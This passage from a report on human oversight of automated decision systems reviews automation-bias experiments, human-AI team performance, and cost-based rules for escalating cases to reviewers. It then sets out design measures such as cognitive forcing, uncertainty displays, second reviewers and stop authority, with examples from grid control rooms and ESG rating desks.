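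*The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends Bainbridge's idea to the people who design work. They tend to treat variation in how people perform as a liability, and try to control it with training, procedures and automation. But few of these measures would work if people didn't adapt them to circumstances. An engineer who phones a power station because a reading looks slightly odd may not be following any procedure. If her call prevents a failure, it may never appear in the statistics on human error, which therefore probably make people look worse than they are.

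### Why agreeing is easier than disagreeing

People also follow a wrong output when the evidence against it is in plain view, a tendency called automation bias. Fading skill and attention therefore don't explain every missed error. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, stress that technical, psychological, social and normative causes can all contribute to this bias and affect one another.

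One reason reviewers miss errors is that they see the program's answer before working out their own. They then tend to ask whether the answer is plausible, and many wrong answers are. For example, the actual emissions of the packaging company's suppliers were 150,000 tonnes. An analyst who worked through the company's purchases of recycled material might well arrive at a figure near that. If the screen already shows 240,000, she may decide that it is about right for a packaging company and go on to the next field.

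Reviewers may also accept a wrong recommendation because rejecting it takes more effort. Approval takes one click, while rejection may mean finding an alternative, writing down a reason and telephoning a colleague. A reviewer may also be blamed more for rejecting a correct recommendation than for accepting a wrong one, because in the second case the system her employer bought made the same mistake.

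The psychologist Linda Skitka gave similar explanations to Aviation Today (2000). She said that people use the computer as a mental shortcut, put in less effort when they share a task, even with a machine, and may treat the computer as an authority that knows more than they do. The magazine also suggested that a pilot who hasn't been following events closely may doubt himself before he doubts the machine.

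It is hard to show that automation bias affected a particular decision. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that this requires knowing what an unbiased reviewer would have decided, which nobody can establish for many decisions. A reviewer who misreads an emissions figure has clearly made an error, but there may be no right answer about whether a fund should exclude a borderline company. Experimenters avoid this problem by introducing the errors themselves.

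### Eighty students and a flight simulator

Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known of these experiments in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes it in detail. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator on a personal computer. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on the map. Each student faced 100 such events over about an hour.

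Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six events and, on six other occasions, gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted.

The students with the automated aid missed 41% of the six events it failed to announce, while those without an aid missed only 3% of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65% of the time. Only one student followed none of the six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter followed all of them.

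Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for the students without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events that the aid got right, and about 6 fewer on the 12 that it got wrong. A company that counts all errors equally should therefore want the aid. But if each error on those 12 events did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as an error on the other 88, the aid would have increased the total harm.

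The same figures show what the students added to the aid. On its own it was right in 88 cases out of 100, and with a student in charge the total was just under 89. The students corrected 47% of its 12 failures, but they also got about 5 of the 88 other events wrong, which almost cancelled the benefit. (They had a joystick to manage at the same time, so some of those 5 were probably slips and not deliberate disagreements.)

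The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. But those who felt they could leave responsibility for the gauges and markers to the aid made more errors of both kinds. So a reviewer may sincerely say that a program is only fairly reliable and still leave the checking to it.

In a follow-up experiment with 144 students, Skitka tested some obvious precautions. Students who worked with a co-pilot, who helped watch the instruments while solving multiplication problems, did no better than those who worked alone. Displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction did not help, and neither did telling students that they must check every one. Students whose training explained the two kinds of error followed fewer wrong instructions, about 2.6 out of 6 compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but they missed as many unannounced events.

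The result for pairs matters for companies that rely on a second signature. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 40% of errors. If their misses are independent, both will miss 16% of errors. But if both trust the same program, or each assumes that the other has checked, both may miss close to 40%.

### Pilots who knew better

Professionals can also miss an automated system's errors, even though they have more experience and more at stake than students in a cubicle. Aviation Today describes an experiment in which pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a simulator with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Before the flight, the researchers reminded them that five other indicators would show an engine fire. During the flight, the warning system announced a fire that the other indicators didn't confirm, and virtually all the pilots shut down the engine. In a questionnaire afterwards,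 the pilots wrote that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it was safer to leave the engine running.

The pilots' quick response to a warning may be a good habit even if it is sometimes wrong, because an unnecessary shutdown is usually less dangerous than a real fire. But the pilots said they would have preferred to check the warning, and training and knowledge did not make them do it.

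Mosier, Skitka and Heers also studied pilots who were used to highly automated cockpits. Making pilots formally accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but those who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern afterwards and couldn't assign the feeling to anyone, so it may only mean that careful people feel accountable. Still, the study suggests that a job description that makes an engineer responsible for the final decision won't by itself make her check the automation.

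The same pilots sometimes remembered seeing signs that hadn't been there but would normally have accompanied the event. Such false memories could mislead anyone investigating a bad decision. An engineer who approved the wrong district might sincerely recall checking the meter readings when she never opened them. A record of what she looked at would be better evidence than her memory.

### Professionals who followed their own preferences

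*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), an experiment for the European Commission, found a different kind of failure. In the experiment, 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany made lending or hiring decisions with recommendations from an AI system. One version of the AI was programmed to be fair, while the other was a generic system that discriminated.

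Gaudeul and colleagues found that the professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system's recommendations as those of the other version. If their oversight had protected against discrimination, they would have rejected more of the discriminatory system's recommendations. They accepted the advice in about 55% of cases, so they were not following it blindly. When a decision has two equally likely answers, a person who never looked at the advice would still agree with it half the time. This fits an earlier account by the EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission unit that ran the project, which reports that the overseers largely ignored the AI.

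The professionals tended to accept advice that matched their own preferences, such as a preference for applicants similar to themselves. According to the EU Policy Lab (2025), the fair AI reduced gender bias, but people's existing biases still influenced the results. In interviews and workshops, the professionals often put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

Skitka's students relied too much on the machine and these professionals gave it little weight, but neither group reliably distinguished good advice from bad. The difference probably comes partly from the task. A student busy with a joystick welcomes a program that watches the gauges, while a recruiter already has views about applicants and doesn't think she needs help. ESG work includes both kinds of task. An analyst may accept whatever emissions figure the software extracts, then overrule its assessment of a mining company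 because she already dislikes the industry.

Laboratory studies also often find that people ignore good advice. McCarley, in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, notes that people tend to disregard imperfect aids, even when the advice would help them. In a review process, this tendency produces false overrides.

### What 106 experiments found

Individual experiments can't establish whether people and AI usually do better together, so *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, AI alone and the two together performed tasks ranging from medical diagnosis to spotting fake reviews. In more than 95% of the human-AI combinations, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

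The results are given as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. A *g* of 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. A positive *g* means the combination did better than what it was compared with.

| Experiments | Combination compared with | *g* |
|---|---|---|
| All | People alone | +0.64 |
| All | The better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| Where people were better than the AI | People alone | +0.46 |
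| Where the AI was better than people | The AI alone | −0.54 |
| Decisions between fixed options | The better of the two alone | −0.27 |
| Creating content, such as text or images | The better of the two alone | +0.19 (not significantly different from zero) |

Suppliers and sceptics can both cite the findings in the first two rows. AI usually helped people, so a company that gives software to previously unaided analysts can expect better results. But on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. If a company's program already outperforms its analysts, giving an analyst the final say may therefore reduce accuracy.

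In experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, which Vaccaro and colleagues use as an example, an AI was right 73% of the time on both of two tasks. People identified birds in photographs with 81% accuracy on their own and 90% with the AI. They identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy on their own, little better than guessing, and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone.

A rough calculation shows that the hotel task had room for improvement too. If the person and the AI made their errors independently, at least one of them would have been right about 95% of the time on birds and 88% on hotel reviews, and someone who always knew which to believe could have matched those figures. People came close on birds but fell nearly 20 percentage points short on hotel reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves,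 which fits both results.

AI explanations, displays of the AI's confidence and the type of participant made no significant difference to these results. Results varied widely between experiments, so the averages are a poor forecast for any particular workplace. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision. Only three experiments assigned each partner particular parts of the work beforehand. Their average result was positive, but with so few experiments it could easily be due to chance.

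The experiments predate today's AI systems. If newer systems are better than people at more tasks, more workplaces will match the fourth row of the table, where the person's involvement made things worse.

### Learning when to disagree

The results may have been poor partly because participants had little opportunity to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same 74 papers in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. The typical experiment was a single session of 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included such feedback for any participants.

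Studies that gave people feedback had somewhat better results. Compared with whichever of the person or the AI did better alone, the two together scored about +0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, although neither figure was clearly different from zero. The contrast was greater when the AI also explained its answers, with scores of about +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. One plausible reason is that a fluent explanation makes a wrong answer more convincing, unless people have had a chance to discover that the AI is sometimes wrong.

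This is a correlation across experiments, none of which directly compared feedback with no feedback. The +0.30 comes from only 24 of the 370 results, so it could turn out to be zero. Berger and colleagues say that experiments would have to vary feedback deliberately to show that it causes the improvement. Still, it would hardly be surprising if people need to learn when a system fails, and 30 cases give them little chance to do so.

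Reviewers get good feedback on their decisions in some energy work and very poor feedback in ESG. An engineer who accepts a mistaken demand forecast sees the real demand within hours. If she rejects a recommendation to change a power station's output, she sees what happened afterwards but not what would have happened if she had accepted it. An analyst who lowers a company's ESG rating may never find out whether she was right, because there may be no event that settles it. Reviewers don't necessarily improve with experience if they never learn which of their overrides were mistakes.

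### Where people improve the result

The bird task suited people because they could already recognise birds without help. Medicine has a larger body of encouraging results. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published between 2015 and October 2025, found that most of the studies reported benefits from combining people and AI, particularly in interpreting diagnostic tests. The benefits depended on training, how well the AI suited the task and the way people worked, and whether people trusted it to the right degree.

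Those results don't necessarily contradict Vaccaro and colleagues. The studies defined success in different ways, and most measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes. If "benefit" means that doctors did better with the software than without it, the results correspond to the +0.64 in the table and don't show that doctors using the software did better than the software alone.

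The favourable cases seem to share the independence that Baum and Laux look for in an overseer. The person was skilled at the task or had information that the AI lacked, and she had some way to tell whether to trust her own judgement or the AI's. The engineer with separate meter readings meets these conditions, as does the analyst who opens the company's report and sees the heading "thousand tonnes" above the figure.

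It doesn't describe an engineer who has only the program's own summary of the grid, or an analyst asked whether an estimate based on an industry average looks right. They are in the same position as the people judging hotel reviews. Their employers may still need them to answer for the decision, for the reasons given earlier, but shouldn't count on them to make it more accurate.

### From the laboratory to the control room

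The students, pilots, recruiters and lenders in these experiments did different work from grid engineers and ESG analysts, so the results apply to that work only by analogy. Some differences favour the engineers and analysts. Engineers train for years, know their equipment, can ask a colleague and face real consequences, whereas a simulated flight lasts about an hour and its participants know that nobody will be hurt.

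Other differences make the real job harder. The aid in Skitka's experiment was wrong 12 times in 100, so students were often reminded that it could fail. A program in a control room might be wrong once in 1,000 recommendations, so an engineer could work for weeks without seeing an error. The students also knew that their gauges were always right, whereas an engineer whose sensor reading conflicts with the program's output has to consider that the sensor may be broken. An experiment that lasts an afternoon also can't measure how ten years of monitoring affects a person's skills.

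The strongest evidence that training doesn't remove automation bias comes from the pilots. The same seems to be true in medicine, where wrong suggestions from software have made radiologists of every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms. It is reasonable to expect trained operators to make the same kinds of error as the students, but their catch rate could be well above or below 47%, depending on how rare the errors are and what other work they have to do.

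### A thousand recommendations a day

In a hypothetical example, a program makes 1,000 recommendations a day and 10 are wrong. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each needs 8 hours and 20 minutes to check them all, longer than a normal working day even without a break. On average, she will see one wrong recommendation every 50 minutes.

If she catches half of the 10 errors, 5 remain. If she also wrongly overrides 2% of the 990 correct recommendations, she adds about 20, which leaves about 25 errors at the end of the day instead of 10. By the inequality given earlier, she would have to keep her false overrides below about 0.5% of the correct recommendations, or 5 a day, to avoid increasing the total number of errors.

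Only 5 of the roughly 25 recommendations she overrides are wrong, so when she and the program disagree, the program is right about four times out of five. If she knew this, she would have good reason to ignore her doubts and approve everything, which would bring the total back to 10 errors. Her employer would then be paying a full-time reviewer who never changes a decision. Oversight can therefore become nominal even when the reviewer is diligent.

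The average catch rate can also hide a decline during the day. If she caught 80% of errors in her first two hours and 40% after that, she would still catch about half overall, but she would be only half as likely to catch an error at 4 p.m. as one at 9 a.m.

So far every error has counted the same. Suppose instead that each wrong recommendation or false override costs £200, except for one recommendation every 100 working days that would cut off a hospital and cost £1 million. The reviewer costs £300 a day. The table shows the average cost over 100 days.

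| Cost over 100 days | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary wrong recommendations | £199,800 | £99,900 |
| The hospital | £1,000,000 | £500,000 |
| False overrides | £0 | £396,000 |
| Reviewer's pay | £0 | £30,000 |
| Total | £1,199,800 | £1,025,900 |

The review saves about £174,000, even though it leaves two and a half times as many errors. Without the hospital, the review would have cost more than twice as much as doing nothing.

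The result assumes she catches the hospital error as often as the others. If that error looks plausible and she has only a 20% chance of catching it, the cost with review rises to about £1.33 million and the company is better off without her review. Her review is worth paying for only if she has at least roughly a one-in-three chance of catching that error. Her success rate on the small errors matters much less.

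False overrides can be serious too, as when the operators at Three Mile Island switched off the pumps. Suppose one of her mistaken refusals could black out a district, also at a cost of £1 million. If the chance of this happening within the 100 days were more than about 17%, the expected loss would exceed the saving.

False overrides cost £396,000, which is most of the extra cost in the table, and nearly all of them were on recommendations that could never have hurt anyone. The reviewer would do more good if she saw fewer of these harmless recommendations and spent longer than 30 seconds on each one that could cut off a hospital.

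## Designing oversight that can change the outcome

A reviewer can spend longer on recommendations that might cut off a hospital's energy supply only if they are separated from the harmless ones before they reach her. Escalation means sending a case from automatic handling to a person, or from one person to a more senior one. A company can use a few figures to decide which cases to escalate, but escalation does little good if the person who receives them can't change the outcome.

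### When to send a case to a person

Reviewing a case is worth the cost when

chance of error × loss × catch rate > cost of review + cost of delay + expected cost of false overrides.

The left-hand side is the average loss that a reviewer prevents. In an invented example, a recommendation has a 1% chance of being wrong, an error would cost £50,000, and the reviewer catches half of such errors. Her review then prevents an average loss of 0.01 × £50,000 × 0.5 = £250. It costs £20, made up of £6 for her time, £4 for the delay and an average of £10 for false overrides (a 2% chance of one that costs £500). The company should therefore review the case. If an error would cost only £1,000, the review would prevent an average loss of £5, which is less than the £20 it costs, so the company should accept the recommendation without review.

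The company needs an estimate of the chance of error, and the obvious source is the program's own stated confidence. The rule then fails worst when the program is confident but wrong, which is most likely in conditions it hasn't encountered before. If the program is 99.99% confident, reviewing the £50,000 case appears to be worth only £2.50, so nobody reviews it. If the program is actually wrong in 1% of such cases, a thousand of them would contain about ten errors, costing £500,000 in total. Reviewing them all would cost £20,000 and prevent about half of that loss.

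A safer escalation rule uses the error rate measured in similar past cases. It also escalates cases with warning signs from outside the program, such as a missing meter reading, an approaching storm or a 99.9% fall in a company's emissions. It escalates every case in which the potential loss exceeds a set limit. When an error would cost £1 million, a £20 review pays for itself if the chance of error is more than one in 25,000, and few companies have enough past cases to establish a rate that low.

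*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes a more formal method called conformal prediction. The program proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a probability chosen beforehand. If the set has one answer, the decision goes through automatically, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. This has made decisions more accurate on some tasks. An ESG program might assign most companies to an industry by itself but ask an analyst whether one company belongs with packaging makers or glass makers. The probability holds on average for cases like those used to set up the method, so the method offers little protection in a new kind of emergency.

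The rule also treats each case separately, although the share of errors a reviewer catches depends on how many cases she gets. If she catches 50% of errors when she reviews 100 cases a day but only 10% when she reviews 500, the extra 400 reviews prevent no additional errors.

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer is effective only if she has the power to affect the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control, and intentions that fit her role. They hold that someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for what happens. Herbert, the personnel manager, lacked the relevant knowledge because his hiring program was opaque.

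Overseers need real power over the outcome. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", which only seem to give them influence, such as a stop button that doesn't work. In a control room, an engineer might refuse to cut off the northern district, but the program might propose the same cut five minutes later and carry it out while she is on the phone. Her refusal should keep the district connected until a person withdraws it. On an ESG desk, an analyst might correct the packaging company's emissions to 84,000 tonnes, but an overnight import might restore the figure of 84. The database should lock a corrected field and recalculate the score before anything goes to clients.

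An overseer needs to know only enough about the system to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it. An engineer who sees only "cut district 14" can't do this. Her screen should also show the age of the address list, the expected effect on the grid and at least one alternative. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for overloaded lines. The dispatcher receives a recommendation with its predicted effect and the program's confidence in it. She can accept it, ask for an explanation, or look for another action, for instance by simulating one with an ordinary power-flow calculation. The last option matters most because it lets her test the recommendation without relying on the AI.

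The control-room tool GridOptions partly supports oversight that can change the outcome. According to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025), it offers operators several plans for preventing congestion over the next 24 hours and lets them decide, but it still needs measures of how uncertain and reliable its plans are. An ESG analyst's problem is simpler, and her firm can solve it by keeping the source page open beside each figure.

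Self-control means the overseer can choose an action and carry it through. Lack of sleep can take this away, as can work too dull to hold anyone's attention. An engineer may look at an alert without taking it in if she is eleven hours into a night shift and the program has made no mistakes so far. Shorter spells of monitoring, broken up by work she does herself, would probably help more than telling her to concentrate. An ESG analyst who receives 600 updated ratings the day before funds rebalance may start clicking just to get through them. Her firm can stagger the updates or hold back the ratings she hasn't reached.

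Finally, the overseer has to want to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other interests. An engineer whose bonus depends on low balancing costs has a reason to accept a cheap plan with too little reserve, so her employer shouldn't reward her for keeping those costs down. An ESG analyst has a similar reason to accept a score, because rejecting it takes more work. The law firm DLA Piper, in *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), warns that this can turn an advisory tool into one that decides. For high-stakes cases, the analyst's employer could ask for a line of evidence whether she accepts or rejects the score.

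The four conditions are useful for finding the weakest point in an oversight arrangement, because an engineer who lacks one of them gets little benefit from the other three. They are less useful for judging whether oversight is good enough. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is sufficient, since this depends on the context. If an engineer misses an error that looks plausible, then almost by definition she did not know enough, and her employer can discover this only by measuring results.

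### Twelve mistaken assumptions

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, took these conditions as the starting point for its own advice. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (September 2025) lists twelve assumptions that organisations wrongly make about oversight and gives a case against each.

| Mistaken assumption | The EDPS's case |
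|---|---|
| The system will operate in the conditions its designers expected | A Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky in 2016, and the driver died |
| It will hand unusual cases to a person | Babylon Health's symptom checker failed to detect serious conditions such as heart attacks |
| Automation doesn't influence human judgement | Radiologists read mammograms less accurately when the AI's suggestions were wrong |
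| A decision isn't automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham frequently followed a program's predictions of reoffending |
| Operators have the authority to decide | An advisory group had no power to change the algorithm that set English exam grades in 2020 |
| People and machines work better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override software that pushed the nose down |
| Operators have the means to override | Advisers in Polish job centres had too many cases and no clear guidelines |
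| Explanations improve oversight | Clinicians chose treatments less accurately when wrong advice came with a simple explanation |
| Oversight makes up for a faulty system | IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended unsafe treatments, which many doctors lacked the time or tools to challenge |
| Operators know what to do | Basque judges and police often lacked the training to interpret a score for the risk of domestic violence |
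| Operators are able to do it | The safety driver of an Uber test car was watching television when it killed a pedestrian in 2018 |
| Operators have fitting intentions | Staff in Australia's Robodebt scheme, under pressure to issue many debt notices, sent them without proper review |

These cases show that each assumption can fail, but not how often. The EDPS chose them as illustrations, and none comes from a control room or an ESG desk. The assumption about unusual cases seems the most dangerous for a grid. Even a program that detects its own uncertainty won't hand over control unless someone has built in a way to do so.

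The EDPS recommends that organisations provide decent working conditions, enough time and training that includes examples of the system's failures. To address Elish's moral crumple zone, they should look for the causes of an accident throughout the organisation instead of blaming the last person involved. The system should have a clear interface and explain its decisions, preferably through a model simple enough for people to follow when the stakes are high. Operators should have expertise in the subject. The EDPS also recommends outside audits, checks on samples of decisions, second reviewers and ways for affected people to report errors.

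Laux proposes "institutionalised distrust", which means designing oversight on the assumption that overseers will sometimes be wrong or biased. Organisations would have to justify in writing their use of the system, rotate overseers, involve several people in decisions and limit each overseer's remit. They would also have to publish how well oversight performs, and affected people could challenge them in court. A grid company could rotate its overseeing engineers more easily than a small rating firm could rotate its analysts, because the firm may have only one who understands mining companies.

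The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) turns much of this into checks for EU institutions. It is a self-assessment and doesn't establish legal compliance. Its most useful warning, which comes before the list, is that a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm is unsuitable and should not go into use until someone has fixed it. If an engineer has to correct every tenth recommendation, her employer should stop using the program rather than give her a better override button.

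### Judging before seeing the recommendation

The evidence for many of the recommended measures varies a good deal. Asking people to judge a case before they see the program's answer is one of the better-tested ideas. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. A simulated AI gave the right advice 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to ask for it. Researchers call these measures cognitive forcing because they make people think before accepting the answer.

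When the AI was wrong about the ingredient, participants who saw its answer immediately followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those who had to think first. Having to think first also raised the share of correct answers in these cases from 8% to 27%. But participants with no AI got 49% of the same cases right, so the forcing measures recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice. Across all cases, including those where the AI was right, the measures made no significant difference to accuracy. They also seemed to help mainly people who enjoy hard thinking.

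Professionals showed a similar trade-off in *Who Goes First?* (2022), where 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 kinds of abnormality in X-rays. Those who saw the AI's opinion from the start identified 71% of the abnormalities it flagged, compared with 65% for those who made a provisional diagnosis first. On the abnormalities that experts usually agree about, the radiologists who diagnosed first were more accurate when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) but less accurate when it was right (94% against 96%). Overall accuracy was about the same either way.

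When participants' provisional diagnoses differed from the AI's, they revised them only about 5% of the time, even though the AI was more accurate overall than either group. Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer may therefore lead reviewers to trust themselves too much instead of trusting the AI too much. A company could address this by requiring reviewers to look at the evidence again whenever they disagree with the AI.

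Forcing measures don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence in which three such measures failed to reduce the AI's influence on 373 participants, and *Who Does What?* cites work in which they may have made automation bias worse. They also take time, which rules them out when an overloaded power line needs relief in two minutes. They suit an ESG analyst better. She could write her own rough estimate of a supplier's emissions before the software shows its figure of 240,000 tonnes, and investigate if the two are far apart. It would make sense to require this only for companies near a fund's threshold.

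### Displaying uncertainty

The EDPS recommends showing operators how confident the system is in each output, but the evidence that this helps is weak. In the experiment with meals, participants who saw the AI's percentage confidence whenever it was low did no better than those who saw only the explanation. Sterz and colleagues describe the benefits found in other research as inconsistent. If the program is overconfident, its scores also mislead the reviewer, the same problem that affected the escalation rule.

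The way a screen displays uncertainty may matter more than the number itself. In the X-ray study, a red triangle appeared beside any abnormality that the AI considered at least 60% likely. Among vets who saw the AI's opinion from the start, 48% identified an abnormality when the AI's confidence was just above 60%, but only 20% did when it was just below. The vets could also see the percentages, which were almost the same in both cases.

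An ESG screen that shows scores above 48 in green and lower ones in red would probably lead analysts to question a company on 47 and accept one on 49. Highlighting all scores close to 48 in the same colour would be better. For grid forecasts, a record of past performance may be more useful than a percentage. An engineer who reads "this forecast was more than 5% too low on 12 of the last 40 stormy evenings" (invented figures) knows roughly how much extra reserve to consider.

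### Explanations

Explanations have the most mixed record. *AI Watchdog* summarises five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem without help. This probably accounts for many of the disappointing results elsewhere. For example, an explanation that points to page 112 of a company's report lets an analyst find a mistake quickly, while a fluent paragraph about why an industry average is reasonable only gives her more reasons to agree.

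In some experiments, explanations made people more likely to accept wrong outputs. The EDPS gives the example of a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients. Their accuracy fell significantly when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation.

The format of an explanation can greatly affect how often people follow wrong AI advice. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some had no AI, while others had a diagnosis in one of three formats from GPT-4, a language model released in 2023. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis about 30% of the time if it came alone or with step-by-step reasoning. They followed GPT-4's wrong first choice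 80% of the time if it listed five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, even though a list of alternatives sounds like a safeguard.

Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy the most overall, by 12.2 percentage points compared with no AI. Part of the benefit may have come from GPT-4 being right more often when it reasoned step by step. The advantage remained after one statistical adjustment for this, but disappeared when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format. GPT-4 was also wrong on only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format, so the 80% figure rests on very few cases. Still, designers of tools that offer grid operators several plans should test whether a wrong plan becomes more persuasive at the top of the list.

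Other explanations have increased agreement without improving judgement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised how often people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. But people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be chance. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy on brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI's prediction. Highlighting the parts of the scan that had influenced the AI added less than one percentage point, which was not significant.

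Staff new to AI may be the easiest to mislead. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that written explanations seemed most convincing to people with no experience of AI, whether or not the AI was right. Showing staff the original evidence looks more promising. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who used the underlying evidence more tended to feel less reliant on the AI, while those who used its explanations more tended to feel more reliant. The correlation is small, and sceptical people may be keener to look at evidence in the first place. But an ESG desk loses little by putting the source page first and the software's commentary behind a button.

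### A second reviewer

A second reviewer can work after the first or at the same time. The EDPS considers sequential review suitable when there is time to deliberate, and simultaneous review better for fast, safety-critical work because neither reviewer knows what the other has decided. In its checklist, the EDPS asks for independent reviewers when a decision has legal effects or a high impact on someone's rights. It also asks for a formal way to settle disagreements, if necessary by sending the case to senior management.

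Whether a second reviewer is worth paying for depends on how independent she is of the first. In the £50,000 example, the first reviewer leaves an average loss of £250 per case. A second reviewer who catches half of the remaining errors prevents another £125 of loss at a cost of £20. If she misses the same errors as the first, she prevents nothing, and Skitka's study of student pairs suggests that this is a real danger. One ESG analyst could start from the company's report and the other from the software's figures, which would make them less likely to both miss the same misread heading.

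The company also has to settle what happens if two control room engineers disagree and time runs out. For an overloaded line, it might decide beforehand that the more cautious action goes ahead, because the line stays overloaded while they argue.

### Workload and practice

Workload limits are easy to justify but hard to set. The EDPS's checklist calls for a maximum number of cases per shift, no other tasks during oversight, and breaks after demanding decisions, but it doesn't specify the number. A company can start from the time a proper check takes. If an analyst needs four minutes per case and has six hours for reviews, she can handle 90 cases. If the escalation rule sends her 150, her employer has to hire another reviewer, delay some decisions or raise the threshold for escalation. Cutting each review to 2 minutes and 24 seconds would let her finish all 150, but she would probably catch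 a smaller share of the errors.

Giving people fewer cases doesn't make the work interesting. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or under 15 seconds each. Many tried to check everything, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the AI was weak and look there, or to concentrate on borderline grades. They also wanted a clear role, a meaningful contribution and contact with other overseers. The workshops were small, and the researchers didn't measure whether any of these changes helped overseers catch more errors. Still, overseers who can choose what to check seem more likely to stay attentive than those who work through a fixed list of cases.

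Practising without the system preserves the skills that Bainbridge expected operators to lose. The EDPS's checklist includes periodic tests of how operators decide without automated support. A control room could switch off its AI tools for one simulator session a month, and an ESG firm could have each analyst rate a few companies a year directly from the companies' reports. The checklist also includes exercises based on known failures, and the EDPS cites research in which experiencing failures directly during training reduced automation bias. A company should repeat the training after a major update, because the new version may fail in different ways.

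### Protection for people who stop a system

In the Polish job centres on the EDPS's list, advisers had the formal power to override automated decisions, but some couldn't safely use it because their local managers, afraid of scrutiny from above, discouraged or even prohibited overrides.

Managers who judge decisions by their outcomes can easily punish good ones by accident. Suppose an engineer sees signs that a dispatch program has gone wrong. She puts the chance at 10%, the loss would be £1 million, and stopping the program costs £20,000. She should stop it, because the expected loss of £100,000 is five times the cost. But nine times out of ten, the program will turn out to have been fine. If her manager reprimands her each time that happens, she will soon learn to wait until she is certain.

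The EDPS's checklist therefore calls for "stop-the-line" authority, the power to halt the whole system when an operator suspects a general fault, without risk of reprisal. This recommendation rests on reasoning and examples, as none of the experiments described here tested it. A company can make protection from reprisal more credible by having someone other than the engineer's line manager judge each stop, based on what the engineer knew at the time. The company can still act against someone who stops a system carelessly or maliciously.

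### A stop that people can use

Even a well-protected engineer won't stop a program if she doesn't know what happens next. The fallback has to be ready before anyone needs to stop the program, and the people on duty have to know what it is. On a grid, they usually can't do the program's job by hand. If a program issues 300 instructions an hour and the team can issue 60 (invented figures), the fallback has to be a simpler way of running the grid. The team might hold power stations at their current output for ten minutes, then make fewer and larger adjustments while keeping more reserve, which costs more but is manageable for three people.

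The person who detects the problem also needs the authority to stop the system without asking permission. DLA Piper suggests that companies ask who may pause a system and how quickly. If a pause needs approval from a director who can't be reached at night, the company doesn't have a usable stop. The engineer can stop the system first and inform the director afterwards. Restarting is less urgent, so it can require a second person's approval and evidence that the fault is gone. In Ohio in 2003, staff restarted the server without checking that the alarms worked.

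Finally, enough people who can run the fallback have to be on duty or close by. A company that has cut its night shift from five engineers to two because the program does most of the work may no longer have a fallback, even if its manual describes one. It can rely on engineers who are on call only if the simple mode is safe for the hour they take to arrive. A full rehearsal on a quiet day would show whether the two on duty can keep the grid stable for that hour.

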